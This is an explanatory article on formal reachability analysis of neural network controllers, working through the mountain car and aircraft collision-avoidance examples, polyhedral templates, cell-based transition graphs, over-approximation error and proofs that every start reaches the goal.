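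In the worked cell, the separate bounds add up to the exact ones. As p increases from −0.50 to −0.49, both −p and −0.0025 cos(3p) decrease, so both terms are largest at the left edge and smallest at the right edge. The same is true of every cell between p = −1.047 and p = 0.

To the right of p = 0, gravity weakens as the car moves right, so the cosine term rises while −p falls. The separate bounds therefore combine values from opposite edges of the cell. For positions from 0.40 to 0.41 with u = 1, they give v' − p' a range of −0.40941 to −0.39934. The exact range is −0.40934 to −0.39941, about 1.4% narrower. The separate bounds are also too wide to the left of p = −1.047, for the same reason.

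There is an easy remedy. The derivative of −p − 0.0025 cos(3p) is −1 + 0.0075 sin(3p), which is never above −0.9925. The whole expression therefore falls everywhere on the track, and its extremes are always at the edges of the cell:

v' − p' ≥ −p_max − 0.0025 cos(3p_max) + 0.0015(u − w)

v' − p' ≤ −p_min − 0.0025 cos(3p_min) + 0.0015(u + w)

These bounds are exact in every cell and do not require searching for peaks and troughs of the cosine. The improvement is small but requires no extra computation.

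### Disturbances and ranges of commands

A disturbance of up to w widens the bounds on v' and v' − p' by 0.0015w on each side and does not change the bounds on p'. With w = 0.5, the worked cell's v' ranges from 0.02050 to 0.02707, and its v' − p' from 0.49050 to 0.50207.

The disturbance also enlarges the true image, to about 7.29 × 10^−5. The polygon grows to 7.36 × 10^−5, 1% too large, and the box to 9.86 × 10^−5, 35% too large. The box looks better than before only because the disturbance has filled some of its empty space. Julian and Kochenderfer plotted one such polygon for w = 0.5 and u = 1 and the next states of 500 random points from the cell, all of which lay inside the polygon. Such a plot can reveal a wrong sign in the program.

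These bounds depend only on the size of the largest disturbance, not on how likely it is. The formulas also work for a network that outputs a continuous command. If the action set is the interval from u_low to u_high, the analyst uses u_low − w in the lower bounds and u_high + w in the upper bounds.

When a cell has two separate commands, it is better to compute a region for each. The polygon for "left" is the polygon for "right" moved down by 0.003. Without a disturbance, a single region covering both would also include the velocities in between, as if the car could coast.

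### Templates and how to choose their directions

The polygons for different cells all have sides in the same directions, and only the constants in the inequalities change. Such shapes are called template polyhedra. The template is a fixed list of linear expressions, such as p', v' and v' − p', each included with its negative so that it is bounded on both sides. *Symbolic Model Checking of Hybrid Systems Using Template Polyhedra* (Sankaranarayanan, Dang and Ivančić, 2008) applied the idea to systems that switch between several kinds of continuous motion. One of its examples uses the same six directions as the mountain car.

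Any closed and bounded set has a smallest template polyhedron that contains it. Finding it takes one optimization per direction, which maximizes the corresponding linear expression over the set. If the set has flat sides and the dynamics are linear, each optimization is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Boxes are the simplest case. With two variables, also bounding their sum and difference turns the box into an octagon. The tightest box around a circle has 27% more area than the circle, and the tightest octagon has about 5% more.

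Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out that such polyhedra let a program avoid listing corners. That matters more as the number of variables grows, since a box in ten dimensions has 20 faces but 1,024 corners. More directions give a tighter fit. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that the reachable set shrinks as the polygon gets more sides, but computing time grows in proportion to the number of sides.

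A few well-chosen directions are therefore more useful than many arbitrary ones. The mountain car example suggests choosing combinations of the next-state variables that cancel a term their equations share. If x' contains 2t and y' contains 3t, then t cancels in 3x' − 2y', so uncertainty about t cannot widen the bounds on that expression. A box, by contrast, allows t to be high in one equation and low in the other at the same time.

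By the same rule, the mountain car's template is still missing the combination v' + 0.0075p'. Position also appears in both equations, and near the bottom of the valley −0.0025 cos(3p) falls by about 0.0075 per unit of p, so this combination cancels nearly all of the position. Adding bounds on it would reduce the polygon's excess in the worked cell from 1.5% to less than 0.01%. Adding bounds on p' + v' instead, which would complete the octagon, would shrink the polygon by only about 0.01%.

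But the slope of the cosine term changes along the track, so 0.0075 would be the wrong factor elsewhere. In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) choose new directions at every time step for a similar reason. They derive the directions from the analyzed network's weights and activation functions, and test the approach on linear systems with neural network controllers.

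Sankaranarayanan and colleagues start their template with boxes and octagons and add expressions from the system's description. They also add the rates of change of expressions already in the template, because their method has to bound those anyway. Expressions that change at a rate proportional to their own value are especially convenient because their future values can be computed from their present ones without truncating a series.

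The property to be proved can also suggest a direction to bound. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, studied networks that make a car follow another one travelling at constant speed. With boxes, the analysis could not rule out a crash, meaning that the distance between the cars falls to zero. Octagons tracked this distance, but they also tracked how far the cars had driven, which grows forever, so the analysis never converged on a set that the cars stay within. A custom template bounded the differences in position and speed and left the absolute positions unbounded. With this template, Bacci and colleagues proved 20 of 22 networks safe for unlimited time.

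But custom directions do not always help. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) returned to the two cars with networks that choose their actions at random, and computed upper limits on the probability of a crash within seven steps. In one configuration the limit was 0.62 with boxes, 0.12 with octagons and 0.53 with a template designed to follow the network's decision boundaries. They suspect that this template grouped together large areas that eventually overlapped the unsafe states. This is only one benchmark, but it fits the cancellation rule, since decision boundaries mark where the command changes, while a box fits poorly because of how the motion links the variables.

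### Climbing and descending aircraft

VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend, is a good place to apply the rule. Let h be the altitude of the other aircraft, the intruder, relative to the pilot's own, and let r be the own aircraft's climb rate in feet per second. The intruder flies level. If the own aircraft accelerates upward at a constant rate a for one second, then

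h' = h − r − 0.5a

r' = r + a

The advisory fixes the range of a, from a_min to a_max. The relative altitude falls when the own aircraft climbs, so the bounds are

h_min − r_max − 0.5a_max ≤ h' ≤ h_max − r_min − 0.5a_min

r_min + a_min ≤ r' ≤ r_max + a_max

Both equations contain the acceleration, and twice the first plus the second removes it:

2h' + r' = 2h − 2r − a + r + a = 2h − r

2h_min − r_max ≤ 2h' + r' ≤ 2h_max − r_min

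In the paper that introduced the method, Julian and Kochenderfer bounded only h' and r' for this system. They added the combined bounds in a later paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

Suppose the intruder is 200 to 210 feet above, the own aircraft is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second, and the advisory is to descend. Julian and Kochenderfer assume a downward acceleration of 12.2 feet per second squared, plus or minus an allowance for the pilot's response. With an allowance of 3, the acceleration lies between −15.2 and −9.2. After one second, the relative altitude h' is between 202.6 and 217.6 feet, and the climb rate r' is between −15.2 and −7.2 feet per second. The box formed by these two intervals would allow 2h' + r' to range from 390 to 428, but it actually lies between 398 and 420.

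In these units, the box has an area of 120, the polygon 88 and the true image 86, so the box is 40% too large and the polygon 2%. The polygon excludes, for example, an aircraft that has pushed down hard, and so is descending fast, but has gained hardly any separation.

A larger allowance for the pilot widens the range of h' by half the increase on each side and the range of r' by the full increase on each side, but it does not change the bounds on 2h' + r'. The rule would still work if the intruder could also climb and descend. If i is the intruder's climb rate, then 2h' + r' − i' equals 2h + i − r, which does not depend on either aircraft's acceleration.

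### Turning aircraft

HorizontalCAS, the companion system, tells the pilot to turn left or right. Its next-state regions are only boxes. Its state consists of the intruder's position relative to the own aircraft (x straight ahead, y to the side) and the intruder's relative heading ψ. The own aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185.

An aircraft with speed s that turns at a constant rate of q radians per second travels s sin(q)/q forward and s(1 − cos q)/q sideways in one second. Julian and Kochenderfer express this with two functions that measure how much the turn changes the straight path:

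e₁(q) = (q − sin q)/q

e₂(q) = (1 − cos q)/q

Both approach zero as the turn rate does. In a strong turn of 3.5 degrees per second, the own aircraft moves 199.88 feet forward instead of 200, and 6.1 feet to the side. Before the change to the own aircraft's new heading, with s₀ and s₁ for the speeds of the own aircraft and the intruder and q₀ and q₁ for their turn rates, the intruder's new forward position is

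x' = x + s₁ cos ψ − s₀ + s₀ e₁(q₀) − s₁ sin(ψ) e₂(q₁) − s₁ cos(ψ) e₁(q₁)

(The paper has a minus sign before s₀ e₁(q₀), but deriving the path gives a plus sign. The difference is about a quarter of a foot in a strong turn.) The formula for y' is similar.

The relative heading occurs three times in this formula, inside sines and cosines, and no fixed combination of x', y' and ψ' removes it. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore find the smallest and largest values of each term separately and add them up. The resulting bounds are sound, but they allow different terms to take their values at different headings.

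The coordinates also turn with the own aircraft, so the program has to rotate the box and put a new upright box around it. For a square box and a turn of 3.5 degrees, the new box is about 12% larger in area, even if the turn rate is known exactly. Uncertainty in the turn rate has a larger effect at long range. If the rate can vary by 0.2 degrees per second either way, an intruder 10,000 feet ahead can end up anywhere in a band about 70 feet wide.

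The turn changes both the relative heading and the sideways position, so the combination y' − Dψ', where D is the distance ahead and ψ' is in radians, would cancel most of the turn's effect. This would need a different template for each cell, because D varies between cells, and Julian and Kochenderfer used only boxes.

Julian and Kochenderfer kept HorizontalCAS's original table of scores but had to train new networks that take the intruder's position in x and y, because those were easier to analyze. The original networks took the intruder's distance and bearing. To move both aircraft forward, a program has to convert these to x and y, update them and convert back, and the resulting bounds were loose. When the intruder is close, its bearing can change by tens of degrees in a second.

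### Other shapes

Boxes remain common because they take little computation. *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) builds a larger system from the closed loop, and a single run of that system gives boxes around all the reachable states. The method then divides the starting set into parts to tighten the boxes. The FABRIC method of Akinwande and colleagues does more computation for each box. It encloses the nonlinear functions between flat-sided upper and lower bounds, combines these bounds with the network in one optimization problem, and finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable. The result is still a box, and they note that using it repeatedly can make the reachable set coarse.

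Zonotopes take a different approach and keep a record of where each uncertainty came from. In the worked cell, write p = −0.495 + 0.005α and v = 0.0225 + 0.0025β, where α and β can each be anything from −1 to 1. Then

p' = −0.4725 + 0.005α + 0.0025β

v' = 0.02379 − 0.00004α + 0.0025β

up to rounding and a remainder of at most 0.00000003, which comes from replacing the cosine with a straight line. The factor β appears in both formulas, so the shear is preserved without anyone having to choose a direction. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the factors, which lets them follow curved sets.

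Researchers are still studying how to replace a nonlinear function with a polynomial. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, note that nearly all current methods use Taylor polynomials, which are very accurate near one point but can fail on a wide set. They use Chebyshev polynomials instead, fitted to the whole set at once. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. Chebyshev polynomials would help little with the mountain car, because Taylor polynomials already work well for cosines, especially on narrow cells.

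A cell-based analysis also benefits less from elaborate shapes. After each step, it replaces the region with all the cells the region touches, which discards the record of shared factors. A tighter region helps only if it touches fewer cells.

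## Following cells over many steps

Once every cell has an action set and a next-state region for each action, following the system through time is mostly bookkeeping. Let C(t) be the set of cells that the system might occupy after t steps. Julian and Kochenderfer start from C(0), the cells that contain the starting states, and proceed as follows:

1. For each time t from 1 to T, begin with an empty C(t).
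2. For each cell in C(t − 1) and each action in its action set, compute the next-state region.
3. Add every cell that this region touches to C(t), unless it is already there.

For the mountain car, C(0) contains every cell, because the car may start anywhere.

The last part of step 3 keeps the calculation small because the algorithm continues from each cell only once per time step, even if many paths lead there. If every cell had five successors, there would be about 10^14 different paths after 20 steps, but the algorithm never has to handle more than the 341,523 cells of the mountain car's grid at each step.

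### The transition graph

The network, the dynamics and the disturbance bound are the same at every step, so the analyst can compute each cell's successors once instead of calling the verifier inside the loop over time, as Julian and Kochenderfer's listing does. The successors can be stored as a transition graph, with an arrow from each cell to every cell that its next-state regions touch. C(t) is then the set of all cells that arrows from cells in C(t − 1) lead to.

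The graph does not depend on where the system starts, so the same graph works for any set of starting states. The successors of two groups of cells combined are the successors of the first group plus those of the second. Changing the disturbance bound requires new arrows, but the action sets stay valid, so none of the verifier's work has to be repeated.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, build such a graph for a taxiing aircraft and search it in both directions. The forward search shows where the aircraft can end up. The backward search starts from the unsafe cells and follows the arrows in reverse to find every cell with a path to an unsafe one. All other cells are safe, so a single backward search classifies every possible start.

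The number of cells is finite, so the sets C(t) must eventually repeat. If C(t + 1) equals C(t), the set never changes again, and the result holds for unlimited time. The sets always reach this point when C(0) contains every cell. C(1) then lies within C(0), and the successors of a subset lie within the successors of the whole set, so C(2) lies within C(1), and so on until the sets stop shrinking. The cells that remain depend on the cycles in the graph, which matter for proving that every start reaches the goal.

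### Why the result is sound

The claim is that if a run of the closed loop begins in one of the starting states, its state after t steps lies in some cell of C(t). The proof needs four premises:

- **Coverage.** Every state the system can be in belongs to at least one cell, and C(0) includes cells that contain all the starts.
- **Complete action sets.** If the network gives a command somewhere in a cell, the cell's action set contains that command.
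- **Valid one-step bounds.** The next-state region for a cell and an action contains every state that can follow, under every allowed disturbance.
- **No dropped cells.** The algorithm keeps every cell that a next-state region touches.

The proof is by induction on time. At t = 0 the claim is true by coverage. Suppose it is true at time t, so the state s lies in some cell S of C(t). The network gives the command f(s), which is in the action set of S because action sets are complete. The next state s' therefore lies in the next-state region for S and f(s), because the one-step bounds are valid. By coverage, s' also lies in some cell S'. The region and S' both contain s', so they touch, and the algorithm adds S' to C(t + 1). The claim is therefore true at time t + 1.

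If a premise fails in even one cell, the proof breaks for every run that passes through that cell.

A path in the graph, however, need not correspond to any run. Suppose a quantity x falls by 0.1 at every step, and the cells are the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. The graph has an arrow from the cell 5–6 to the cell 4–5, since 5.05 moves to 4.95, and an arrow from 4–5 to 3–4, since 4.05 moves to 3.95. But no run goes from 5–6 to 3–4 in two steps, because a state that has just entered 4–5 is near the top of that cell, and only states near the bottom move to 3–4 in the next step. The graph still contains this path because it records which cell the state is in but not where in the cell it is.

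### The error from rounding outward

This loss of position makes the sets grow. From the cell 5–6, the next-state region is 4.9 to 5.9. It reaches only 0.1 into the cell 4–5, but the algorithm adds the whole cell. It adds another whole cell at each later step, starting with 3–4. After five steps, the cells cover 0 to 6, although x can only be between 4.5 and 5.5. If x = 0 means a crash, the analysis reports a possible crash after about five steps, although a real crash is at least 50 steps away.

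The mountain car cell from the previous section, with positions from −0.50 to −0.49 and velocities from 0.020 to 0.025, gives a similar result. Suppose all cells have this size and lie on a regular grid. The next-state polygon for "right" is only about 2% larger than a cell, but it touches five cells. Four meet at p = −0.470, v = 0.025, which is inside the polygon. The fifth covers positions from −0.490 to −0.480 and touches the polygon only along the line p = −0.480. The algorithm keeps all five, so the area grows almost fivefold in one step. The box would have touched six cells, so the polygon's much better fit saves one cell.

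Rounding outward adds up to one cell width on each side at every step, which matters most when the system moves only a small fraction of a cell per step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) show this effect in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, using a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle with a camera and a convolutional network. They divided the state space into 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 meters by 0.3 meters per second, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 0.015 meters per step, but its next-state region still touches the next cell. In the analysis, a nearly stationary car almost 60 meters away can therefore reach the obstacle in about 99 steps, or five seconds, while a real car moving at 0.3 meters per second would cover about 1.5 meters in that time.

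As a result, the step-by-step analysis could not prove any cell safe, although simulations found failures in only 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. Having the controller act less often helped, because the car then moves farther between roundings. With an analysis that covers three steps at once, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% at 20 commands per second to 7.4% at 10 and 3.5% at 5. The slower controllers drove slightly worse, with 1.7% and 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation. Also, a proof about a controller that acts 5 times per second does not cover one that acts 20 times per second.

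The other obvious remedy is to use smaller cells where the system moves slowly, which Julian and Kochenderfer did for the mountain car.

### The wrapping effect

Methods without a grid have a related problem, the wrapping effect. It arises when a program encloses the reachable set in a simple shape at each step and computes the next step from that shape rather than from the set. The standard example is a square that turns by 45 degrees per step. The smallest upright square around the turned one is √2 times as wide. Each further step turns the latest enclosure and encloses it again, which widens it by the same factor. After eight steps, the true set has made one full turn and is back where it began, but the enclosure is (√2)^8 = 16 times as wide as the original square.

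A fine grid does much better on this example. Suppose 100 × 100 cells fill the square and each next-state region is exact. Rotating a set does not change distances, so the only new error at each step comes from rounding outward, which adds at most one cell diagonal. After eight steps, the cells extend at most 8 × √2 ≈ 11.3 cell widths beyond the true set, so the region they cover is at most 23% wider than the square.

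More generally, let e(t) be the farthest that the cells of C(t) extend beyond the true set. If a step multiplies distances between states by at most L, and rounding and loose bounds add at most d, then

e(t + 1) ≤ L e(t) + d

If L is below 1, as when a controller steers all states toward a common target, the error never exceeds d/(1 − L). For L = 0.9, this bound is 10d. If L is above 1, the error can grow exponentially, and the grid delays but doesn't prevent this growth. The formula does not hold across a decision boundary, where two neighboring states can get opposite commands.

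### Carrying one set along the trajectories

Most current tools carry one starting set forward instead of using a fixed grid, and keep a formula for how the current state depends on the starting state. The zonotopes of the previous section use linear formulas. A Taylor model uses a polynomial plus a small interval that covers the error. For the network, the tools often bound the command between two linear functions of the state, as alpha-beta-CROWN does.

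These linear functions avoid much of the cell method's relaxation. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* argues that applying both extreme commands at every state is excessively conservative, since a real controller would rarely give both at the same state. With linear bounds, a state near one end of the set gets only commands that are plausible there. By also splitting the starting set, the method reduced conservatism tenfold compared with the best earlier method, in half the computing time. The simplest scheme in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* also uses such bounds but doesn't keep the formulas from step to step. It bounds the closed loop over a box and uses the resulting box as the next input, which brings back the wrapping effect.

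The advantage of carrying a set forward is that it works with many state variables. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, combine Taylor models with linear bounds on a graphics processor and handle systems with up to 72 dimensions. A grid over 72 dimensions with only two cells per dimension would have 2^72 cells, more than 10^21. For speed, they limit the polynomials to linear terms and a few quadratic ones. They note that errors can still accumulate over long horizons.

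Four tools attempted twelve problems in this year's round of an annual friendly competition. One problem in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) is to prove that a drone with twelve state variables climbs to a set altitude and stays there for the rest of a five-second run. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the range of each uncertain starting value to a hundredth of its original width.

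Two other problems were harder. In one, a spacecraft has to limit its speed while docking. Simulations look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows out of control, and no tool has completed a proof for the full problem. In the other, a cart has to balance a pole. Only CORA produced a proof, and only for a starting set 40% as wide as intended in each dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the analysis more conservative. That would be the same difficulty as with the braking car, even though this method doesn't use cells.

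The starting sets in the competition are small. In its version of VerticalCAS, the intruder's relative altitude at the start varies by only 4 feet, and the tools treat four initial climb rates separately. They also fix a rule for the pilot's acceleration, such as always taking the middle of the allowed range. Julian and Kochenderfer's cells cover altitude differences of up to 3,000 feet either way, and their analysis allows any acceleration in the range at every step. Large sets are harder for the competition tools to handle because advisories are discrete, so when a set crosses a decision boundary, a tool has to track it under two commands. CROWN-Reach verifies at each step that only one advisory is possible.

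A fixed grid limits both the size of each set and the number of sets. It also handles all starting states together, however far apart they are. But every step discards the state's position within its cell, which a Taylor model would keep. This trade-off is often worthwhile for a system with two or three state variables and a wide range of starting states. With twelve state variables, even ten cells per variable make 10^12 cells, so a full grid is infeasible.

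### Several steps at once

The loss of position matters less if the analysis rounds less often. In the example where x falls by 0.1 per step, computing five steps at once gives a region from 4.5 to 5.5, which touches only the cells 4–5 and 5–6. The set of touched cells then advances by one cell width every five steps instead of every step.

In *OVERT*, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) base their method on this idea and criticize the step-by-step approach, citing Julian and Kochenderfer's method as an example. (Kochenderfer also co-wrote *OVERT*.) They argue that computing a separate set at each step compounds the looseness, and that splitting the sets into cells to repair this scales poorly with the number of state variables. Both points are right, and the rounding example above shows that looseness can still compound with cells. They also say the method relies on tools for hybrid systems,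 which mix continuous motion with sudden switches, and that these tools scale poorly. This is less convincing, because Julian and Kochenderfer derived their bounds by hand and mentioned such tools only as an option for more complex problems.

OVERT replaces each curved function in the dynamics, such as a sine, with upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces. A ReLU network is already piecewise linear, so several steps of the closed loop can be written as one large optimization problem with linear constraints and yes-or-no variables. Solving it for the smallest and largest value of each state variable at the last step gives a box, without having to enclose the states at the steps in between in boxes. Problems that cover many steps take too long to solve, so OVERT periodically computes a box and starts again from it.

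Sidrane and colleagues tested this on a pendulum that must not swing too far over 25 steps. Boxes computed one step at a time were too loose for a proof. With joint calculations for steps 10, 20 and 25, their tool, OVERT, proved the property for two networks. The joint calculations for the larger network took just under 12 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for the one-step boxes. The longest calculation, for a cart with a rotating weight and a larger network, took a little over 18 hours. Another tool, NNV, carried sets forward without boxes on a smaller version of the cart problem. It was tracking nearly 2 million polytopes by step 8 and did not finish within 12 hours.

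Cai and colleagues combine the two approaches by keeping the cells but rounding only after every second or third step. To do so, they connect several copies of the controller and the dynamics into one large network. They also need the sets for the steps in between, since a danger could lie there, so they compute those separately from the same starting cells. For the aircraft that Katz and colleagues had analyzed with 16,384 cells, they compared three versions:

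| Analysis | Cells after two steps from one cell | Cells in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on the command, then on the motion | 55 | 661 |
| Network and motion together, one step at a time | 40 | 383 |
| Network and motion together, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 |

All three versions prove that the aircraft ends up near the center line. The difference between the first two rows comes from pairing each state with commands that the network can give there, and from using sets that fit better than boxes. The difference between the last two comes from rounding half as often. For this aircraft, the pairing and better-fitting sets together remove more cells from the final set than the less frequent rounding does.

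Rounding affects the results far more for the braking car, which moves much less in each step. Analyzing one step at a time proved no cells safe, while analyzing two steps at once proved 384 safe and three steps 2,669. When a transformer, another type of image network, replaced the convolutional network, the numbers were 390, 2,890 and 5,707 for one, two and three steps. More than three steps was impractical because the combined network became too large.

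Joining the network and the motion also loses the flexibility that the 2019 method gets from keeping them separate, because the verifier now has to handle the dynamics too. Alpha-beta-CROWN failed on the taxiing aircraft because the steering equation contains a tangent, which goes to infinity at 90 degrees. The first rough bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, so the bounds on the next state were infinite. Cai and colleagues had to switch to a verifier that analyzes ReLU networks exactly, which is feasible only for networks of moderate size.

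### Value functions on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also uses a grid, but it stores a number at each grid point instead of a list of successors. Let l(s) be the distance from state s to the danger zone, negative inside it. The stored number, V(s), is the smallest l that the worst disturbance can cause within the time considered, starting from s. If V(s) is positive, s is safe and V(s) is the safety margin.

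In discrete time, the calculation works backward from the end. With k steps remaining,

V₀(s) = l(s)

Vₖ₊₁(s) = the smaller of l(s) and the lowest Vₖ(s') over all disturbances

where s' is the next state. This resembles the value iteration that produced the mountain car's table, with the worst case in place of the average and the smallest distance in place of the total reward. In continuous time, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

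The next state usually falls between grid points, so the program interpolates the value there. This avoids most of the error from rounding outward. In the example with x falling by 0.1 per step and a crash at x = 0, the values are Vₖ(x) = x − 0.1k. Interpolation between whole numbers is exact for this function, so the method correctly finds that a start at x = 5 is safe for 49 steps, compared with about five using cells of the same width.

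*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this to controllers that rely on imperfect state estimates. It treats the estimation error as another disturbance. For a simple controller, the method can find the worst error exactly and also gives a concrete counterexample wherever safety fails. For a neural network, it uses a verifier to bound the command at each state over all possible estimation errors, much like an action set. It then assumes the worst command within those bounds, which is conservative but sound.

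The exact solution of the equation is sound in this sense, but standard solvers only approximate it. Their error shrinks as the grid gets finer, but unlike the cell method, they don't round it toward the safe side, so a state with a small positive value may be unsafe. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of cells does.

### Between the time steps

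The sets C(t) describe the system only at whole time steps. This omits nothing for the mountain car, whose model has no states in between, but aircraft keep moving between steps. For example, two aircraft might fly toward each other at 200 and 185 feet per second on parallel paths 480 feet apart. They are less than 500 feet apart horizontally while the distance between them along their paths is less than 140 feet, both before and after they pass each other. At a closing speed of 385 feet per second, they cover those 280 feet in 0.73 seconds, so an analysis with one-second steps can miss that they came this close.

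A simple remedy is to enlarge the danger zone. At any moment, the nearest whole second is at most half a second away, and the distance between the aircraft can change by at most 192.5 feet in that time. So if the aircraft are at least 692.5 feet apart at every whole second, they are never less than 500 feet apart. But the larger zone will make some true safety properties impossible to prove.

Taylor-model tools can avoid this loss because their polynomials include time as a variable, so they bound the motion over each whole interval. The command still changes only at fixed moments, and the result can depend on this timing. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the command as changing continuously, and it found a run in which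 the same network violates the specification.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues extended the cell method to controllers that act continuously. For each cell, they simulate several runs over one time step and enclose the start and end points in a region with some margin. Within that region, they replace the network with a linear formula plus an error range. The closed loop then becomes an ordinary differential equation with bounded uncertainty, which CORA can analyze. CORA computes the states at the end of the step, which determine the arrows of the graph, and all states along the way. If any state along the way leaves the region where the formula applies, the program enlarges the region and starts again.

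The sets along the way cover every moment between two steps, so they can be used to meet the objection. The published algorithm uses them only to check that the linear formula applies. To rule out danger between steps, an analyst would also have to compare them with the danger zone, which takes little extra work.

The approach also separates the rounding from the control frequency, because the program rounds to whole cells once per analysis step, however often the controller acts. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues compared the share of cells from which the analysis finds that the aircraft stays on the runway:

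| Commands per second | Cells found safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

The last figure is not yet proven, because it depends on the error range covering the difference between the network and the linear formula everywhere in the region. This condition replaces the premise that action sets are complete. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN and a second verifier to check it, but for about 80% of the cells neither tool reached an answer, even with a 12-hour limit for alpha-beta-CROWN. Most of the other cells passed, but a few had counterexamples about 5% outside the range. Widening all the ranges by 10% reduced the share of safe cells only slightly, to 83%, but the verifiers still could not resolve most of the queries.

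## Proving that every start reaches the goal

An analyst can also use the transition graph to prove that every run reaches the goal. For the mountain car, the analysis starts with all cells and follows the arrows, and the proof is complete once only goal cells remain. This happens exactly when the graph has no cycle outside the goal.

### The no-cycle condition

A goal cell is a cell that lies entirely inside the goal. Before the analysis starts, the analyst redirects the arrows so that goal cells lead only to goal cells. Cars from different starts reach the goal at different times, and without this change an early car might leave before the last one arrives. After the change, a non-goal cell belongs to C(t) only if some path has stayed outside the goal for all t steps.

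C(t) eventually contains only goal cells if and only if no cycle runs entirely through non-goal cells. The proof uses the fact that C(t) consists of the cells where paths of t arrows end. If such a path ends outside the goal, all its cells are non-goal cells, because no arrow leads out of the goal.

Suppose first that there is a cycle of non-goal cells. A path can go round it any number of times, so C(t) contains some cell of the cycle at every t and never shrinks to the goal.

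Suppose that C(t) never shrinks to the goal, and let N be the number of non-goal cells. Then C(N) contains a non-goal cell, and the path that ends there has N + 1 cells, all outside the goal. There are only N such cells, so the path visits one of them twice, and the stretch between the two visits is a cycle.

If the system can start only in certain cells, only the cycles reachable from those cells matter. A cycle doesn't prove that any real run fails to reach the goal, because a path in the graph may not correspond to any real run.

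### Arrival times and ranks

Without cycles, there is a longest path through non-goal cells. If it has L cells, then C(L − 1) contains a non-goal cell and C(L) does not, so every run reaches the goal within L steps.

Each cell also has its own bound, called its rank. Goal cells have rank 0, and the rank of any other cell is one more than the highest rank among its successors. Every step lowers the rank by at least one until the system reaches the goal, so a car that starts in a cell of rank 40 arrives within 40 steps. Computer scientists call this assignment of ranks a ranking function and use the same method to prove that programs terminate. If the cells formed a cycle, they could not be ranked this way, because each cell on the cycle would need a higher rank than the next.

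The ranks can be computed from the goal outward. In the first round, every cell whose successors are all goal cells gets rank 1. In each later round, a cell gets a rank once all its successors have one. If the graph has cycles outside the goal, cells with a path into one never get a rank. All other cells do, which proves that they reach the goal. The forward sets would show only that the proof for all starts had failed.

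Ranks can be well above the true arrival times. Suppose x falls by 0.1 per step, the goal is x ≤ 0, and the cells are 0.06 wide. One step leads into the next cell down or the one after. The slowest path always moves to the next cell, so it advances only 0.06 per step. From x = 6 the rank is 100, although the true arrival time is 60 steps. A path in this example can fall behind the true motion by up to one cell width per step, so making the cells much smaller gives much better bounds.

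### Finding the cycles

Two cells belong to the same strongly connected component if paths lead from each to the other. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (2025) lists algorithms, such as Tarjan's, that find all the components in time proportional to the size of the graph. *Global Dynamics of Ordinary Differential Equations* (2024) calls a component recurrent if it contains at least one arrow, so a single cell with an arrow to itself is recurrent. The proof therefore succeeds exactly when every recurrent component lies in the goal. If it fails, the analyst can examine the recurrent components outside the goal.

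Mathematicians who study dynamical systems use the same kind of graph to map a system's long-term behavior. *Morse Graphs* (2022) does this for robot controllers. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026) compresses the states of systems with many variables into a few variables, then uses recurrent components in the same way.

### When a cell leads back to itself

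The shortest cycle is a self-loop, an arrow from a cell to itself. A single self-loop outside the goal blocks the proof that every start reaches the goal, so we want to know when a mountain car cell has one.

Let the cell be P wide in position and V high in velocity. Either of two conditions rules out a self-loop:

- The lowest speed in the cell exceeds P. Every car then moves farther in one step than the cell is wide. (The cars must all be moving the same way, so the cell cannot contain zero velocity.)
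- The velocity changes by more than V in one step, in the same direction everywhere in the cell. Every car then leaves through the top or the bottom.

With boxes as next-state regions, there is a self-loop whenever both conditions fail. The polygon rules out slightly more self-loops when the car is slowing down. To remain in the cell, the car must still be above the cell's lowest speed after the loss, so there is no self-loop if the lowest speed plus the smallest loss in one step exceeds P. If the cell has several actions, the analyst has to check each one.

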